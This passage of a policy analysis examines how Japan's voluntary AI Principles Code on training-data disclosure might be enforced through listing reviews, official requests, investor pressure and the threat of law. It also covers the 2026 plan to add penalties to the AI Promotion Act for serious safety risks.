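Okada made the same request about listing reviews at the Tokyo Stock Exchange and elsewhere. The chair then called on the next speaker, so the minutes contain no answer from the Secretariat.

Okada did not say that any exchange was planning to use the code this way, but there is a precedent. Tokyo's listing rules require listed companies to either follow each principle of Japan's Corporate Governance Code or explain why they don't. An exchange could treat the AI code similarly, or its reviewers could just start asking applicants about it.

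This pressure would fall mainly on Japanese start-ups that hope to list in Tokyo and would have little effect on a large American developer that raises money elsewhere. Fukui warned the panel about this kind of imbalance in December 2025.

### Requests from officials

According to Akinai, the Secretariat, with help from ministries and trade bodies, also encourages companies to file. On 23 October, digital minister Furukawa said the government would follow up as it saw what companies filed and update the code as necessary.

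Such requests can work in an industry that deals with the same ministry every week, because a company that wants a subsidy, a permit or a seat on the next study group has reason to comply. But the government recently had trouble getting information from AI companies even when a law supported its requests.

Under Article 16 of the AI Promotion Act, the government gathers information about AI, analyses cases in which AI has infringed people's rights or interests, and responds with guidance and advice. In an outline of 18 November 2026, the government admitted that some companies had not cooperated with an investigation under this article, the online newspaper Nihon Jiji Shimbun reported in *AI Act Review Outline Limits Penalties to Ignored Reports and Orders* (2026). The outline does not identify the companies or the investigation, which may not have concerned copyright. Still, a company that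 refuses to cooperate with a statutory investigation is unlikely to act on a circular from its trade association.

### Why investors listen to each other

The drafters modeled the Principles Code on Japan's Stewardship Code, under which asset managers, insurers and other institutional investors publish how they oversee the companies whose shares they hold. Japan's Financial Services Agency publicly lists the more than 300 investors that have accepted the Stewardship Code.

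The most important readers of those explanations are the investors' clients. The Government Pension Investment Fund, one of the largest pension funds in the world, tells its asset managers to adopt the Stewardship Code and considers their stewardship when it evaluates them. A manager that explains itself badly therefore risks losing the fund as a client.

Even readers with this much power often get poor explanations. In *Corporate Governance in the UK*, Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud (2010) studied 245 British companies covered by the country's corporate governance code. Compliance rose between 1998 and 2004, but companies that departed from the code often gave standard, uninformative reasons. In his official 2018 review of Britain's accounting regulator, John Kingman judged the British Stewardship Code, the model for Japan's own stewardship code, ineffective in practice. He suggested that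 the government consider abolishing it if it kept producing only boilerplate.

Creators have much less power over AI companies than a pension fund has over its managers. An illustrator is not the developer's client, and under Article 30-4 the developer usually doesn't need her permission. She can block its crawlers, complain in public or sue, but she can't take back the drawings it already has. Users can switch to another service, but one subscription is worth very little to a large company, and few people will give up a tool they like because of the developer's explanation about crawling records.

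Some rights holders are in a better position because they own something a developer may want to license, such as a newspaper group's century of articles or a studio's popular characters. A developer that hopes to sign a contract with them has a reason to take their questions seriously.

Other government work may also give individual creators some power. *Japan's 2026 IP plan moves AI copyright, piracy battles into growth strategy* (Sekiguchi, 2026) reported that the annual plan in June set up work on stronger civil remedies and collective enforcement of rights. If a hundred illustrators could share the cost of one lawsuit, a developer would have more reason to answer them before they reached court. Collective enforcement would probably improve compliance with Principle 2 more than any change to its wording, but so far the government has only planned this work.

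### Too weak or too strong?

The Communist Party's newspaper, *Akahata*, published the harshest criticism two days after the panel approved the draft. Its article, *Generative AI Regulation Gutted* (2026), said that the rules had no legal force or penalties, strongly reflected the wishes of business and neglected the protection of rights. The minutes partly support this, since most of the August changes favoured AI businesses. But "gutted" wrongly suggests that an earlier draft was binding.

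Many Japanese internet users similarly doubted that businesses, especially the major overseas ones, would comply without enforcement, according to *Japan adopts new guidelines urging AI companies to disclose training data* (Amber V, 2026). Many were still glad to see an effort to prevent infringement. The article is a short news report and does not cite a survey.

Some respondents to the consultation proposed sanctions. One wanted the government to be able to publicise it when a company gave a false or inadequate explanation or used its terms of service to override the principles, and to issue a recommendation or restrict the company's business. Another thought disclosure was already "a respectable deterrent", even if some businesses considered it meaningless. Disclosure may deter conduct that a company would have to admit to, such as ignoring robots.txt when crawling, but it is less of a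 deterrent to anything the company can leave out by claiming it is a trade secret.

Industry groups were pleased that the code is voluntary. The Business Software Alliance welcomed the statement that the code has no legal force, but urged the government not to rush it into effect, arguing that nobody had sufficiently analysed its possible side effects on Japan's economy and AI industry. It also feared that Principles 2 and 3 would encourage abusive and expensive lawsuits. Yosuke Okada and the respondents who objected to the list feared that the code would become compulsory in practice, but the alliance did not argue this.

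The two sides are mostly talking about different companies, so they contradict each other less than they seem to. *Akahata*'s complaint fits a global developer that doesn't need Japanese government contracts or a Tokyo listing, while Okada's fits a start-up that needs both. A voluntary code can be weak for the global developer and nearly compulsory for the start-up. Creators have more reason to want answers from the global developer.

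Okumura had more modest expectations. AI is a new field, and neither the people who want information nor the companies that hold it are sure what companies should provide. Okumura therefore saw the code as a reference point for their discussions, which the government would gradually improve. This fits Principle 1, where a weak first disclosure can lead to a better one next year, but it is less reassuring under Principle 2, because an illustrator preparing a lawsuit now can't wait for the next edition.

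### The threat of something stricter

Under the code's revision clause, the government will revise the code if necessary, taking account of how companies respond and what other countries do. The clause sets neither a revision date nor the number of companies that would have to sign up for the government to consider the code a success.

The Secretariat went further at the August meeting, saying it would watch how Principles 2 and 3 worked and would have to consider legislation if the need arose. A respondent to the consultation had asked for a clearer commitment that the government would start considering a law if a certain number of companies did not follow the code.

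A threat like this can work without anyone carrying it out, because a company may prefer answering a few questions to facing a statute. But the government has to be able to tell when the voluntary approach has failed, and its filing procedure will not help much. The Secretariat can count how many companies have filed, but the form has no field for how many questions a company received, how many it answered or how long it took. On the form, a company that rejected 500 requests would look the same as one that received none. Companies could publish these numbers in their yearly updates, which would take little effort and reveal nothing about their models.

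Companies also have some reason to doubt that a law would follow. The Business Software Alliance said the Secretariat had been watching California's Assembly Bill 412, which would have required developers to tell copyright owners, on request, which of their works had been used for training. According to the alliance, the state legislature judged the bill unfit to pass because nobody had properly analysed its economic effects, and the bill will go no further. The alliance used this to argue for delay in Japan, so its account is hardly neutral. The European Union's legal duty to publish summaries of training data shows that such legislation is possible, although that duty does not give creators individual answers.

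### The planned penalties in the AI Promotion Act

In late November 2026, a government panel outlined a bill to add penalties to the AI Promotion Act. The published plans do not apply these penalties to companies that ignore the code, although the code's opening sentence refers to the Act.

A Cabinet Office working group began discussing the revision on 28 October and saw a first draft on 11 November, as Nihon Jiji Shimbun reported in *AI Act Review Considers Safety Duties and Orders Backed by Penalties* (2026). On 18 November the group produced an outline with five elements:

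- AI providers above a certain level of capability would have to take safety measures.
- They would have to report serious harm, and answer when the government demanded a report.
- The government could recommend safety measures and order companies to take them.
- Companies that breached the reporting duty or an order would face penalties.
- Japan's AI Safety Institute, which evaluates models, would have a larger role.

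The group limited the plan to risks of serious social disruption, such as AI that behaves in unexpected ways or helps people carry out cyberattacks or terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It thought a single law for all AI risks would be inappropriate, and wanted the government to keep handling other problems through existing laws and guidelines. Copyright is one of those other problems, so the outline leaves the code voluntary.

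Under this plan, a developer would face no penalty for never replying to an illustrator who asks whether it trained on her website. The same developer could face one if it offered a highly capable model that someone had used in a major cyberattack and ignored the government's demand for a report.

Even for safety, the penalties would be indirect. A company that developed a dangerous model or failed to take precautions would be punishable only if it then defied the government. Foreign services would be covered if people in Japan used them to a certain extent. Companies that build another company's AI into their products might not have the same duties as the AI's provider.

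The panel outlined the bill on 27 November. In *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties*, Jiji Press described a duty on providers of advanced AI to take measures against cyberattacks, apparently with OpenAI and Anthropic in mind. A Kyodo News report, which a Chinese technology site republished on 29 November, also described safety measures and the reporting of serious incidents. Faisal (2026), in *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth*, gave the maximum penalties as a fine of 100 million yen for a business and a year in prison for an individual. Neither the working group's earlier outline nor Jiji's report includes figures, so these need confirmation. The government still has to finish the bill and submit it to parliament.

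Two of the companies that accepted the code also gave the working group their views. Google advised against a rigid approach and against duties that apply before a company releases a model. SB Intuitions asked the government to limit reports to what it needed and to avoid an excessive burden from handing over trade secrets. The company also wanted the rules to work the same way wherever a provider or its servers are located, so that companies in Japan would not carry more of the burden. Fukui makes a similar complaint about the code.

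Companies can still learn something from the revision about the threat of legislation. About a year and a half after parliament passed a law without sanctions, the government decided that voluntary cooperation was not enough for one group of risks. It could reach the same conclusion about training data. If it used the same indirect penalties, which are fairly mild, a developer would be punished only for refusing to answer an official's questions, not for what it trained on. But the working group recommended against extending the law to other risks, so a company that has decided to wait has no reason yet to change its mind.
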